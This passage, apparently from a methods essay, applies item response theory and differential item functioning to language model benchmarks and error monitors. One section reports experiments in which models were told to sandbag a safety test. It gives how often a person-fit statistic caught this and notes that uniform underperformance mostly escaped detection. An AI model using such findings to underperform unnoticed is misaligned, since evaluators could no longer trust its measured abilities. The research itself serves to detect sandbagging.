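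An IRT model can fit well whether its probabilities describe chances within each respondent or frequencies across respondents of the same ability. Ellis and van den Wollenberg, in *Local Homogeneity in Latent Trait Models*, showed that moving from one reading to the other requires a separate assumption that the two match. Nobody can check this assumption with people. In *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, Rasch wrote in 1966 that many repetitions would let a researcher estimate each person's chance on each item directly, but that people would soon recognise the questions. He instead split the chance into a person's part and an item's part, and admitted that this might seem "rather bold, possibly even artificial". Borsboom and colleagues remark that a proper test would need brainwashing between repetitions. A language model that starts each run with no memory of the last one meets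 that condition, so the assumption can be tested on language models.

The limited evidence suggests that it fails. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a language model repeatedly answered a questionnaire in the role of each of 200 different people. Its answers within one role varied only about a third as much as a Rasch model fitted to human answers implied. This figure may not apply to benchmark questions, since the language model was imitating people on a questionnaire, but it is consistent with the all-or-nothing results on LeetCode.

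At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable next word, so it should give the same answer on every run. Its chance of answering each item correctly is then either 0 or 1, and the 88% can only be a frequency across models of that ability. All 119 failures would recur on a second run, so they all count as model-specific failures on those exact wordings, including any that a trivial rewording would reverse.

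Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all variation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected their answers at this setting through a commercial service, then collected some of them again. On one benchmark, models' results changed on a median of 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA, where a small change in an answer can push its score across a threshold, the median was 25%. One model's TruthfulQA results had changed on 33.6% of items after two months, far more than resampling could explain, which suggests that the model's behaviour had changed under the same name. Repeated runs meant to measure chance variation should therefore be close together in time.

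The same data give good evidence that models have repeatable peculiarities. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that a 40-item ability test could not distinguish on any of the eight benchmarks, yet these pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. If these disagreements were only chance, each model would contradict itself when rerun about as often as it contradicted the other model in its pair. On the benchmark with stable scoring, models contradicted themselves much less often than that. On TruthfulQA the comparison is less clear.

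### Rewordings, groups of items and predictable residuals

Rewording a question shows whether a model's failure extends beyond the original wording. Qwen3-8B's error on the square-root problem disappeared in all seven rewordings, so it did not. The rewordings need to be equivalent. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires that prompt variants keep the same task, benchmark content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring, so only the instructions around a question can vary. Rewording the question itself tests more, but it can make the question easier or harder for every model. Running the reference models on the rewordings too would show whether this had happened.

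An experiment in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) shows how much rewording a question can reveal to a model. It used 1,145 everyday requests that cannot work as stated, such as a plan to fuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station, padded with numbers to prompt calculation. The researchers took the cases in which four models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked again with the problem spelled out. More than 90% of the new responses were correct. This is useful evidence that the models had the relevant knowledge, but a question that spells out the problem is a different and easier item.

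A peculiarity that a model shows every time under one wording may still disappear under another. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) measured five models' preferences among 15 outcomes, using five instruments and repeating each five times. Differences between models that held across all the instruments made up 2.7% of the variance, while differences that changed with the instrument made up 18.6%. So only about an eighth of the model-specific variance that repeating one instrument would have confirmed held across instruments. Preferences may well be less stable than the correctness of answers, and instruments differ from one another more than rewordings do. Still, a researcher who repeats only the original wording could greatly overestimate how many weaknesses will matter to users who phrase questions differently.

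Groups of similar items can reveal a weakness even with one run per item. Suppose the focal model has a predicted 0.88 chance of answering each of 25 unit conversion questions correctly. It should fail about 3, with a standard deviation of 1.6. If it fails 10, the group's standardised residual is (3 − 10) / 1.6, or about −4.3. Unlike a single answer's residual, a group's is roughly normally distributed, so luck is a poor explanation for one this large. The result still doesn't show which of the ten failures would happen again, and it is convincing only if the researcher chose the group before looking at the answers, because a search through hundreds of possible groups will find some with large residuals by luck.

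The last way to find out what causes the residuals is to try to predict them. A researcher trains a predictor of the focal model's residuals on some items, using the question text or the focal model's activations, and tests it on other items. Random variation between runs can't be predicted, so if the predictor beats guessing on the new items, part of the residual must have another cause. That cause could be an error in the difficulty estimates. For example, if the estimates were too low for long questions, question length would predict the residuals of every model in the pool. To show failures peculiar to the focal model, the predictor should therefore do better on that model's residuals than on those of other models.

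Even a perfect predictor of this kind may score poorly. Suppose all the items have a predicted chance of 0.88, but the focal model's actual chance is 0.98 on half of them and 0.78 on the other half. A monitor that sorted every item into the correct half would have an AUROC of only 0.74 and would explain less than 10% of the variance in single answers, because the rest is luck. An AUROC of 0.65 within a band of equal difficulty could therefore reflect a large part of the model-specific variation that can be predicted.

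### When a second ability looks like a quirk

Many residuals look idiosyncratic only because several abilities have been modelled as one. For example, a model with an ability of 2 in arithmetic and 0 in recalling facts has a 0.88 chance of answering an arithmetic item of difficulty 0 correctly, and a 0.50 chance on a recall item of the same difficulty. If it answers 100 of each, it gets about 69% right overall, so a one-dimensional fit puts its ability at 0.8 and predicts 31 failures of each kind. The model actually fails about 12 arithmetic items and 50 recall items. The 19 extra recall failures look idiosyncratic, but anyone who knew the two abilities would have predicted them.

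Adding the second ability removes this pattern. The predicted chances become 0.88 and 0.50. The average squared residual falls from 0.214 to 0.178, and the remaining error in this example is purely random.

Researchers can distinguish a second ability from one model's quirk by comparing it with other models. If some models are better at arithmetic than at recall and others are the reverse, residuals on recall items will rise and fall together across the pool, and the software can estimate a second ability from these correlations. A weakness that only one model has barely affects the correlations, so it stays in that model's residuals. But a fit with enough abilities would leave no residuals, so researchers have to choose the number of abilities by testing each fit on models it didn't include.

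Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this with the answers of 134 models to 5,055 safety items. Three abilities, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, described the benchmarks best in their main analysis. In the check on models left out of the fit, the log-likelihood rose by 14,718 with a second ability, 6,794 with a third and 2,286 with a fourth. Two abilities scored best on the stricter Bayesian criterion. The three extra abilities together closed only about 8% of the gap between the one-ability fit and perfect prediction. The remaining 92% is a mix of narrower skills, quirks of single models, noise in the scoring and errors in the item estimates, and it is impossible to tell from these data alone how much of it is model-specific.

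### Unusual patterns of answers

A person-fit statistic pools all of a model's residuals into one number, which says how improbable its whole pattern of answers is at its estimated ability. Drasgow, Levine and Williams introduced the common version, l_z, in 1985. It starts from the log-likelihood of the answers,

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)],

where the sum runs over the items. It then subtracts the value expected at that ability and divides by the standard deviation:

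l_z = (l − E) / √V, with

E = Σ [P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P)] and

V = Σ P(1 − P) [ln(P / (1 − P))]².

A strongly negative l_z means the model failed easy items and passed hard ones more often than its estimated ability predicts. For example, suppose a model of ability 0 answers five items of difficulty −2 and five of difficulty 2. In each row below, it gets five right, so its estimated ability is the same.

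| Pattern | l_z |
|---|---|
| All easy items right, all hard items wrong | 1.16 |
| One easy item wrong, one hard item right | −0.79 |
| Two easy items wrong, two hard items right | −2.74 |

The second row is not unusual. Each item has a 12% chance of a surprising answer, so one or two surprises in ten items are normal. If all the items were equally hard, every pattern with the same total would be equally probable, and l_z could not distinguish them.

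Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used l_z to look for sandbagging, in which a model hides its usual behaviour during a test. They instructed models to do this on all or part of a 196-item safety test. They set the alarm threshold at −0.87, the l_z value below which 10% of 171 models without such instructions fell. The threshold would have been −1.28 if l_z had followed a standard normal distribution, as textbooks often assume.

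At this 10% false-alarm rate, l_z flagged 90% of the runs in which the change affected one category of items and 97% of those in which a particular phrase triggered it. It flagged only 35% of the runs in which the change affected every item, and 18–20% under two of the three versions of the instructions, because a uniform change makes a model look like an ordinary model of a different ability. Uniform changes moved the estimated ability by a median of 1.69, while selective changes moved it by at most 0.35. Comparing the new ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of the uniform cases, and the two tests together caught 94–97% of each kind, but the comparison requires a trustworthy earlier estimate. These figures come from only about 30 runs of each kind, and models trained to hide their behaviour might be harder to catch than models told to hide it.

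A 10% false-alarm rate is high if sandbagging is rare. Among 1,000 models of which 20 sandbag selectively, l_z would flag about 19 of the 20 and 98 of the others, so only about one flag in six would be correct. A model that isn't sandbagging can get a low l_z if its abilities are uneven, for instance if it is good at the arithmetic in the hard items and bad at the recall in the easy ones.

A more basic limitation of l_z for predicting errors is that it describes a pattern and does not identify the item that the model will fail next. In the example with ten items, 25 patterns have one easy item wrong and one hard item right, and all 25 have the same l_z. A low value is a good reason to distrust predictions based on difficulty for that model and to examine its residuals item by item. A normal value is weak reassurance, because five repeatable failures among thousands of items would barely change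 it.

### Whether other models share the leftover failures

Other models may share a residual even if it repeats across runs. The most direct check is to correlate the residuals of the model being studied with its own residuals from a second run, and then with other models' residuals. If the first correlation is high and the others are near zero, the model has weaknesses of its own. If the others are also high, the models share an ability that the fit left out, or they belong to the same family.

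Studies of which models fail together often don't compute residuals. Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on a set of impossible requests and compared each pair's failures by Jaccard similarity, the number of items that both models failed divided by the number that at least one failed. The models fell into two clusters. Overlap was highest among the weaker open-weight models, and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped least with the others. Wu and colleagues conclude that weak models converge on the same failures while Claude has the most idiosyncratic ones.

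This conclusion is doubtful because Jaccard similarity depends heavily on how often each model fails. The two weakest models fell into the trap on about 90% of items, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 45%. Two models that each fail 90% of items independently have an expected similarity of about 0.82. A model that fails 45% cannot have a similarity above 0.5 with one that fails 90%, even if the weaker model shares all its failures. Much of the reported pattern could therefore come from ability alone. Wu and colleagues also kept items that had already caused a strong model to fail, which would tend to raise the overlap. They fitted a Rasch model to the same answers, but used it to compare types of trap. Correlating the residuals from that fit would have been a better test of whether the failures are shared.

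In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) use residuals, but to compare a group of models with a group of people. They had 17 open-weight models rate 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Eight people had already rated the same summaries on these criteria. For each group, they fitted a separate extended Rasch model that predicted each rating from the quality of the summary, the strictness of the rater and the usual strictness for that criterion. The average size of the residuals showed where a group's ratings stayed erratic, which they call residual hardness.

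Agreement between people and models about quality is a poor guide to their agreement about residual hardness. For the summaries, the correlation between people and models was a moderate 0.37 for quality but only 0.15 for residual hardness. When Cong and colleagues kept only expert human raters and models with at least 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but stayed low, at 0.09, for residual hardness.

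The low correlation may exaggerate the difference between people and models, because an average of eight noisy residuals is still noisy. If only 30% of the variation in each group's residual hardness were repeatable, an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.5. Measuring only the size of the residuals also discards their direction, so a summary that people rate too high and models rate too low counts as equally hard for both.

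But some of the mismatch is systematic. Cong and colleagues called a rating task hard for a group if its residual hardness was above that group's median. By this standard, 75% of the consistency ratings were hard for the models and 51% were hard for the people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Simple features of the texts, such as length and the number of digits, predicted which tasks would be hard for the models but easy for the people, with an AUROC of 0.63 on held-out tasks, which is too high to be due to chance. But these results are averages over 17 models, so the weakness is one that many models share and people lack. It would be wrong for a monitor built for one of those models to count it as specific to that model.

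## Testing whether a question is harder for one group of models

A weakness that many models share and people lack is a difference between two groups of respondents. So is a weakness common to one developer's models, or to models when they answer in Swahili. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis looks for such differences one item at a time, among respondents of equal ability. An item has no DIF if

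P(right answer | θ, focal group) = P(right answer | θ, reference group)

at every ability θ. The focal group is the one whose difficulties the researcher wants to find, and the reference group is the standard of comparison.

Two groups of models can differ in accuracy on an item without DIF if they differ in ability. Suppose weak models have a 50% chance of answering an item correctly and strong models have a 90% chance, regardless of developer. If one developer has 20 weak models and 60 strong ones, and another has 60 weak and 20 strong, the first developer's models will average 80% on the item and the second's 60%, entirely because the first has a larger share of strong models.

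In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 81 models on 398 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark that scores whether models refuse harmful requests. Closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, averaged 0.776, and open-weight models averaged 0.507. But when the researchers compared models of equal overall refusal ability, they detected no difference between the two groups on any prompt.

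DIF is uniform if the gap between the two groups' log-odds of a correct answer is the same at every ability, and non-uniform if the gap grows, shrinks or reverses as ability rises. For example, weak models from one family might miss a trick question more often than weak models from another, while strong models from both families answer it correctly.

### Groups, matching and anchors

The researcher should first choose the groups, before looking at the results. Stewart and colleagues compared only developers with at least eight models, which left OpenAI, with 21, and Anthropic, with 11.

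The next step is to match models on ability, using either an IRT estimate or the number of right answers on the other items. Matching works only where the groups' abilities overlap, and the ability bands should be narrow. If a band runs from 0 to 1 and only one group's models cluster near the top, that group will do better on most items even without DIF.

Matching also relies on items that may show DIF themselves. Suppose two groups have the same ability, but two of a test's ten items are harder for the focal group by 2 on the log-odds scale. The ten items are then 0.4 harder for the focal group on average. If a researcher assumes that this average difference is zero, the two items appear only 1.6 harder for the focal group, and the other eight appear 0.4 easier.

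The remedy is to match on anchor items, which the researcher assumes work the same way for both groups. One way to find them is purification, in which the researcher removes from the anchor set the items with the largest apparent shifts, recomputes the scale from the rest, tests every item again, and repeats these steps until the set stops changing. The table shows the result for this example and for one in which eight of the ten items are harder for the focal group.

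| Items harder for the focal group | Kind of item | True shift | Apparent shift at first | After purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | shifted | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 2 of 10 | unshifted | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 8 of 10 | shifted | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 8 of 10 | unshifted | 0 | −1.6 | −2 |

In the second example, purification throws out the two sound items and keeps the eight faulty ones. The researcher concludes that the focal group is less able by 2 and that two items favour it. The researcher can't detect the mistake from the answers, because the true description and the mistaken one give every respondent the same chance of success on every item. DIF analysis can therefore find items that behave differently from most of the others, but not a shift that affects most of the test. This limitation matters most when the groups are very different. *Position* (2025) argues that comparing people with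 language models on one test requires evidence that the items measure the same thing in both.

### Three tests for an item

The Mantel-Haenszel test compares the groups within each ability band and then pools the comparisons. In this example, each group has 40 respondents in each of two bands.

| Ability band | Reference right | Reference wrong | Focal right | Focal wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
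| High | 36 | 4 | 27 | 13 |

The odds of a right answer are the number right divided by the number wrong. In the low band they are 1 for the reference group and 1/3 for the focal group, so their ratio is 3. In the high band the ratio is about 4.3. The common odds ratio combines the bands:

α = Σ (reference right × focal wrong / n) / Σ (focal right × reference wrong / n),

where n is the number of respondents in the band, here 80. This gives

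α = (7.5 + 5.85) / (2.5 + 1.35) ≈ 3.47.

The testing industry usually converts α to the delta scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35. The result here is −2.92, and the minus sign means that the item is harder for the focal group. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, set out the three customary size classes:

| Class | Size of delta, ignoring its sign |
|---|---|
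| A, negligible | below 1, or not significantly different from zero |
| B, intermediate | at least 1 and significantly different from zero, but short of class C |
| C, large | at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1 |

A delta of 1 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.53, which lowers a 50% chance to about 40%. A delta of 1.5 lowers it to about 35%. In the worked example, the standard error is about 0.90, so the delta of 2.92 is more than two standard errors above 1 and the item falls in class C. With a quarter as many respondents and about the same success rates, the standard error would double, the effect would no longer differ significantly from zero, and the item would fall in class A. An item can therefore fall in class A just because the groups were too small. Exam boards seldom have this problem. In Maeda and Lu's data on gender, an average item had answers from more than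 1,300 girls and 1,300 boys.

The Mantel-Haenszel test can miss DIF that changes direction. If the reference group gets 10 of 40 right in the low band and 30 of 40 in the high band, while the focal group gets 20 of 40 in both, the common odds ratio is exactly 1. Logistic regression can detect this pattern. It models the answer as

log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G),

where R is the respondent's score on the other items, and G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. The researcher fits the equation with R alone, then adds G, then adds the product. A clear improvement from adding G indicates uniform DIF, and one from adding the product indicates non-uniform DIF. The effect size is usually the gain in R², a measure of how much of the variation the equation explains.

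The IRT likelihood-ratio test replaces the score R with ability as the IRT model estimates it. The researcher fits both groups' answers together, with the same parameters for the anchor items in both groups and a separate average ability for each group. One fit also gives the tested item the same parameters in both groups, and a second fit lets them differ. The test statistic is

2 × (log-likelihood of the second fit − log-likelihood of the first).

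If only the difficulty b is allowed to differ between groups, a statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If the discrimination a can differ too, the threshold is 5.99. A difference in b alone is called uniform DIF, and a difference in a makes it non-uniform. The test uses the data efficiently, but it needs enough respondents to estimate an item separately in each group. Stewart and colleagues chose the two simpler tests because they could not establish that groups of 21 and 11 models were large enough.

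Any test run on hundreds of items will produce false alarms. At the 5% level, about 20 of 398 items would look significant even if none had DIF. One remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. Stewart and colleagues used a stricter method. They simulated 5,000 response matrices without DIF, recorded the largest test statistic in each, and flagged a real item only if its statistic exceeded the 95th percentile of those maxima.

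### Chatbots and students on the same exams

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) treated people as the reference group and chatbots as the focal group. They used answers from 931 high-school students on a 22-item chemistry test and from more than 4,800 people on the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each took both tests 20 times, producing 120 sets of answers per test.

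| Test | Flagged by Mantel-Haenszel | Flagged by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, 22 items | 17 | 10 |
| Entrance exam, 40 items | 29 | 10 |

The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged all 20 items that logistic regression flagged, but in the opposite direction each time. A reversed label is a more likely explanation than a disagreement between the methods, which is how Zeinfeld and colleagues interpret the result. On chemistry item 6, 48% of the chatbots' answers were right, compared with 92% of the students', although the chatbots did slightly better on the test as a whole. The Mantel-Haenszel results list this item as a chatbot advantage, which can hardly be correct.

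To measure false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of people, 50 times for each test. The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged many items once or twice and a few as often as five times. Logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam, but it was unstable on three chemistry items that barely correlated with the rest of the test. They therefore recommend logistic regression, restricted to items that correlate at least 0.20 with the rest. That restriction is sensible, but they seem to judge the Mantel-Haenszel test too harshly. A test at the 5% level should flag a sound item in two or three of 50 samples, so most of the flags they saw are within the expected error rate.

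The check also doesn't account for the main weakness of the data, which is that the 120 chatbot responses come from only six chatbots, whereas the people in the replacement samples answered independently. If two runs of the same chatbot have a correlation of 0.7 on an item, 120 runs contain about as much information about chatbots in general as 8 independent responses would. The p-values are calculated as if all 120 were independent, so they would be far too small. A better check would copy the answers of six students 20 times each, with small random changes, and count how many items the tests flagged.

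Even so, some gaps are too large to dismiss, and they suggest which features of a task affect chatbots and students differently. Two chemistry experts examined the items that logistic regression had flagged. Chatbots did better than students of equal ability at assigning oxidation states, tracking a concentration through several dilution steps, and answering a question about dissolving salt, where students often wrongly think of sodium chloride as made of atoms. Chatbots did worse on two questions with incomplete diagrams of particles in solution and on two gas calculations that required careful reading.

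The experts also blamed the number of steps in the gas calculations. This explanation is doubtful because the chatbots did well on the dilution question, which also had several steps. The experts knew which group each item favoured and did not examine unflagged items for comparison, so their explanations are best read as hypotheses to test on new questions.

### The same questions in different languages

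The groups can also be the same models tested under different conditions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compares how about a hundred models answer the same questions in English and in translation. A difference between the groups therefore can't come from their containing different models.

The study fits a Rasch model separately in each language. Its anchors are the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks vary least across languages. It lines up the two scales on the anchors, measures how far every other item's difficulty moves, and controls the false discovery rate at 5%. The two benchmarks are MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU.

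| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Languages compared with English | 10 | 6 |
| Tested items flagged, on average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average shift in difficulty (log-odds) | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Across both benchmarks, the average shift changes a 50% chance of success by about 22 percentage points. Among flagged items, the change is about 38 points. Swahili accounts for much of the MMLU average, with 69% of items flagged and a mean shift of 2.67. The other five languages have an average of 24% of items flagged.

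These are shares of the tested items, which exclude the anchors, the most stable quarter of the questions. If none of the anchors has DIF, the share for all of MGSM is about 36%. Choosing the anchors from the same data also makes them look more stable than they are. If translation made every question harder, including the anchors, the method would count that as lower ability in the language.

Part of the DIF may come from the Rasch model's assumption of equal discrimination. Suppose models' ability is 2 units lower in Swahili. The log-odds of success then fall by 4 on an item with a discrimination of 2, but by only 1 on an item with a discrimination of 0.5. Under the Rasch model, the first item would appear harder in Swahili and the second easier, even if the translations were perfect. This could help to explain why science, technology and mathematics questions have the highest share of flagged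 items in MMLU, at 45%, even though the difficulty ranks of scientific questions are more consistent across languages than those of other questions.

An error predictor should estimate a question's difficulty in the language the model will use. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) instead assumes that a question is equally hard in every language and attributes any remaining difference to ability. That assumption may be harmless for averages over many questions, where shifts in difficulty in opposite directions can cancel, but it would be a poor one for predicting whether a model will fail a particular Swahili question.

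### Unfair question or second skill

A flag shows that an item behaves differently, but not why. Ackerman and Ma (2025), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, trace DIF to a second skill. DIF occurs only when the item draws on that skill and the groups differ in it among respondents who are equal in the first. A mathematics problem told as a long story, for example, is harder for poor readers than for good readers with the same mathematical ability. If the item's discrimination on the second skill is 1 and the groups differ in that skill by 1, the odds ratio is up to 2.7, or a delta of about −2.4, which is class C in a large enough sample.

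In this account, the item is faulty because the test's designers did not mean to measure the second skill. Ackerman and Ma add that groups with identical abilities can still show DIF if they solve problems in different ways. This seems especially relevant to chatbots and students.

Maeda and Lu dispute the idea that the second skill is usually unwanted. They trained a language model to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 mathematics and English questions for American pupils. The text explained 32% of the variation in DIF between girls and boys, and 4% to 20% for seven other pairs of groups. Many of the words that drove the predictions named parts of the curriculum. Questions containing words such as "summarize", which tended to appear in writing tasks, favoured girls. If girls write better than boys with the same total score, the writing tasks are measuring a skill the test should measure,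 and deleting them would make the test worse.

The same data could equally mean that boys do better on everything except writing. Maeda and Lu suggest that the writing tasks are flagged because they are the minority, like the two sound items in the purification example. The evidence for their view is indirect, since a word can predict DIF without causing it. But their view is consistent with the fact that exam board reviewers often can't say what is wrong with a flagged question.

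Something similar happened with AI models on HarmBench. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on one overall score, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 13 items. HarmBench contains direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When the researchers matched models separately within each type, only one flag remained. This suggests that the overall score had mixed several abilities, which is the same problem that makes a second ability look like a model's quirk in the residuals.

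However, the drop from 13 to 1 does not prove this. Suppose one developer had trained its models badly on copyright requests specifically. Those models would get a low copyright ability score, the researchers would match them with other models that are weak on copyright, and the test would no longer detect the difference. Matching on a narrower score hides more of the real differences, so Stewart and colleagues do not rule out real differences between the developers.

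Fairness depends mainly on whether a second skill belongs in the test. This matters less for predicting errors, because the question is harder for the focal group either way. But the cause still affects whether the finding applies to other questions. If a family of models is weak at reading diagrams, it will probably fail other questions with diagrams, but if the question was mistranslated, the finding helps predict errors only on that question.

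### From a family to a single model

Model families seem to show far more DIF than groups of pupils. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) compared three families with Llama models of similar ability on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. They placed 42.9% of the questions in class B or C for Mixtral, 44.9% for Solar and 30.2% for Yi. Only 4,714 questions, about a third, were in class A for all three families. In Maeda and Lu's data, only about 6% of questions had a delta of 1 or more between girls and boys. Exam boards write their questions to avoid DIF, which explains some of the difference.

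Shared base models probably explain some of the DIF too. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 leaderboard entries include only 869 distinct models, from only 50 combinations of base family and size. The Mantel-Haenszel test treats each entry as an independent respondent, so an error that dozens of fine-tuned versions inherit from one base model counts dozens of times. The DIF is real for those versions, but it is poor evidence about the developer's next base model. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) found that family differences partly recur among models from separate owners, although separate owners can start from the same base model.

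Dropping the near-copies leaves small groups. With groups of 21 and 11 models and a pass rate of two thirds, an odds ratio has to reach roughly 5 to be significant in a single test, and roughly 20 after a correction for 398 tests. Finding no significant difference with groups this small therefore rules out only very large differences. Simulating the significance thresholds doesn't account for relatedness if the simulation treats models from one developer as independent.

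Running a single model 40 times produces 40 rows of answers, but the group still contains only one model. As *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* points out, repeated runs describe only how repeatable the model is. If the model fails an easy item in all 40 runs, any of the tests will show a huge and highly significant effect. But any model normally fails some easy items, and the tests would flag every such failure that repeats. They would confirm only that the failures repeat, which a few runs can show more simply.

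Researchers can use DIF analysis to study a single model by treating two conditions as the two groups. For example, they could run the model 40 times on the English questions and 40 times on the Swahili ones, or with the answer options in two different orders. The anchor items measure how much the model's performance changes overall, and the test identifies items that change more than that. It is appropriate to judge these differences against the variation between runs because the conclusion concerns only this model.

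Conclusions about anything broader than a single model require testing more than one. To study a model family, researchers should test several separately trained models from it, not fine-tuned copies of one. To study the effect of language, they should give the same varied set of models the questions in both languages. The cleanest test of a training method compares each of many base models with and without the training, so that developer, size and date don't differ between the groups. The sample size is then the number of base models.

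Family-level DIF can still improve a prediction for one member. Suppose a model's ability and the item's difficulty predict an 88% chance of success. If the item also disadvantages the model's family by the odds ratio of 3.47 from the worked example, the chance falls to about 68%. This adjustment is an average for the family, and a particular member may have no trouble with the item. Once the model has answered that item or similar ones several times, its own record predicts its performance better than the family average does.

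## Testing whether an error monitor knows more than difficulty

Repeated runs and DIF analysis can show that a model has weaknesses of its own, but showing that a monitor detects them requires a separate test. Researchers have six designs for such a test. The least demanding compares the monitor with predictors that use no data from the monitored model's runs. The strictest compares failed and successful runs of one model on one task, which fully controls for difficulty but requires many repeated runs.

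### Baselines that never see the focal model at work

The most direct baseline is leave-one-model-out difficulty, which is calculated from other models' answers to the same questions. A text baseline is a classifier that predicts the focal model's errors from the question alone. An external probe predicts these errors from another model's activations as that model processes the question. If any of these baselines has the same AUROC as the monitor, there is no evidence that the monitor uses anything specific to the focal model.

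Beating a difficulty baseline is weak evidence that a monitor detects more than difficulty, because the baseline may measure difficulty poorly. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, analysed 67,074 runs of one coding model on 6,306 programming tasks. A text baseline that used the task description and the name of the code repository had an AUROC of 0.616. Predictors that read the first 2 to 20 turns of a run reached 0.66 to 0.67, but they could not tell failed runs from successful runs of the same task, so their whole advantage came from recognising hard tasks. The model's failure rate on its other runs of the same task, a much better measure of difficulty, had an AUROC of 0.974.

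A monitor's failure to beat a baseline is also ambiguous, because researchers usually train text baselines and external probes on the focal model's own record of right and wrong answers. If that model is bad at unit conversion, the classifier will learn to flag unit conversion questions without seeing the model's activations. A tie then shows that the monitor's information was available from outside the model, but some of that information may still concern the model's own weaknesses rather than difficulty shared across models. Comparing the baseline with a second copy trained on other models' errors would show how many of the focal model's own weaknesses the question text can predict.

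### Comparing answers of similar difficulty

The next design sorts items into bands by leave-one-model-out difficulty and computes the AUROC only from pairs in the same band. It needs a difficulty estimate for each item and enough errors in each band.

Even coarse difficulty bands can explain part of the link between a warning sign and failure. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, collected 2,500 runs by five coding agents and looked for warning signs such as search loops, in which an agent searches or reads files at least ten times in a row without editing or testing anything. Search loops occurred in 56% of failed runs and 41% of successful ones. They were also more common on harder tasks, as measured by how long people need for the fix, occurring in 34% of runs on easy tasks, about half of those on medium tasks and 68% of those on hard tasks. If search loops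 depended only on these three levels of difficulty, they would still occur in 50% of failed runs and 43% of successful ones. Difficulty therefore accounts for about two fifths of the 15-point gap, and finer bands might account for more.

Wide bands leave some differences in difficulty uncontrolled. Suppose half the items in a band have a 30% chance of failure and the other half a 50% chance. A monitor that only separates the two halves has an AUROC of 0.60 within the band. Narrower bands reduce the problem but contain fewer pairs. A simple check is to compute the AUROC of the difficulty estimate itself within the bands. This AUROC should be close to 0.5.

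Regression avoids cutting the scale into bands. The researcher fits

log-odds of an error = β₀ + β₁D + β₂S,

where D is the log-odds of failure that the reference models' answers predict at the focal model's ability, and S is the monitor's score. The first fit uses D alone and the second adds S. A likelihood-ratio test, as in DIF analysis, shows whether S improves the fit. The researcher also compares the AUROC of the two fits on new items, because with enough data even a useless improvement becomes significant. As Bulut points out, a study with one attempt per question has to rely on this kind of added value over a question-only baseline.

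*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) applies the method to coding agents. A measure of task difficulty had an AUROC of 0.92, while predictors that read the agents' runs had 0.62 to 0.63. Adding one predictor's score to difficulty and model ability changed the AUROC by −0.001 (90% interval −0.003 to 0.000). This interval is narrow enough to be good evidence that the score added nothing useful, whereas a non-significant result alone could have come from too little data.

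The regression can be misleading if it assumes a linear relation between D and errors when the true relation is curved, because S may then improve the fit just by capturing the curve. Allowing a curved relation with D solves this. Measurement error in D is harder to deal with.

### When the difficulty estimate is noisy

Bands and regression remove only the difficulty that the estimate captures. A monitor that detects some of the remaining difficulty will appear to have information specific to the focal model.

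Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use ice cream sales to show that controlling for a noisy measure of a confounder can leave a false correlation. Ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise on hot days. In simulated data for 120 days, controlling for the recorded temperature removed the correlation between them, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt left a partial correlation of 0.33. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40% of their variance reflected the real temperature and the rest was noise. The false correlation was significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation.

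The same thing happens with monitors. Suppose 500 items are truly hard for the focal model, with a 70% chance of failure on each, and 500 are easy, with a 10% chance. Sorting items by the reference models' answers places 80% of each kind in the right difficulty band. The monitor also classifies 80% of each kind correctly. Within each kind, its mistakes are independent of the sorting mistakes, and it has no other information.

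| Band, by the reference models | Monitor | Items | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | flags | 340 | 226 | 66% |
| Hard | doesn't flag | 160 | 64 | 40% |
| Easy | flags | 160 | 64 | 40% |
| Easy | doesn't flag | 340 | 46 | 14% |

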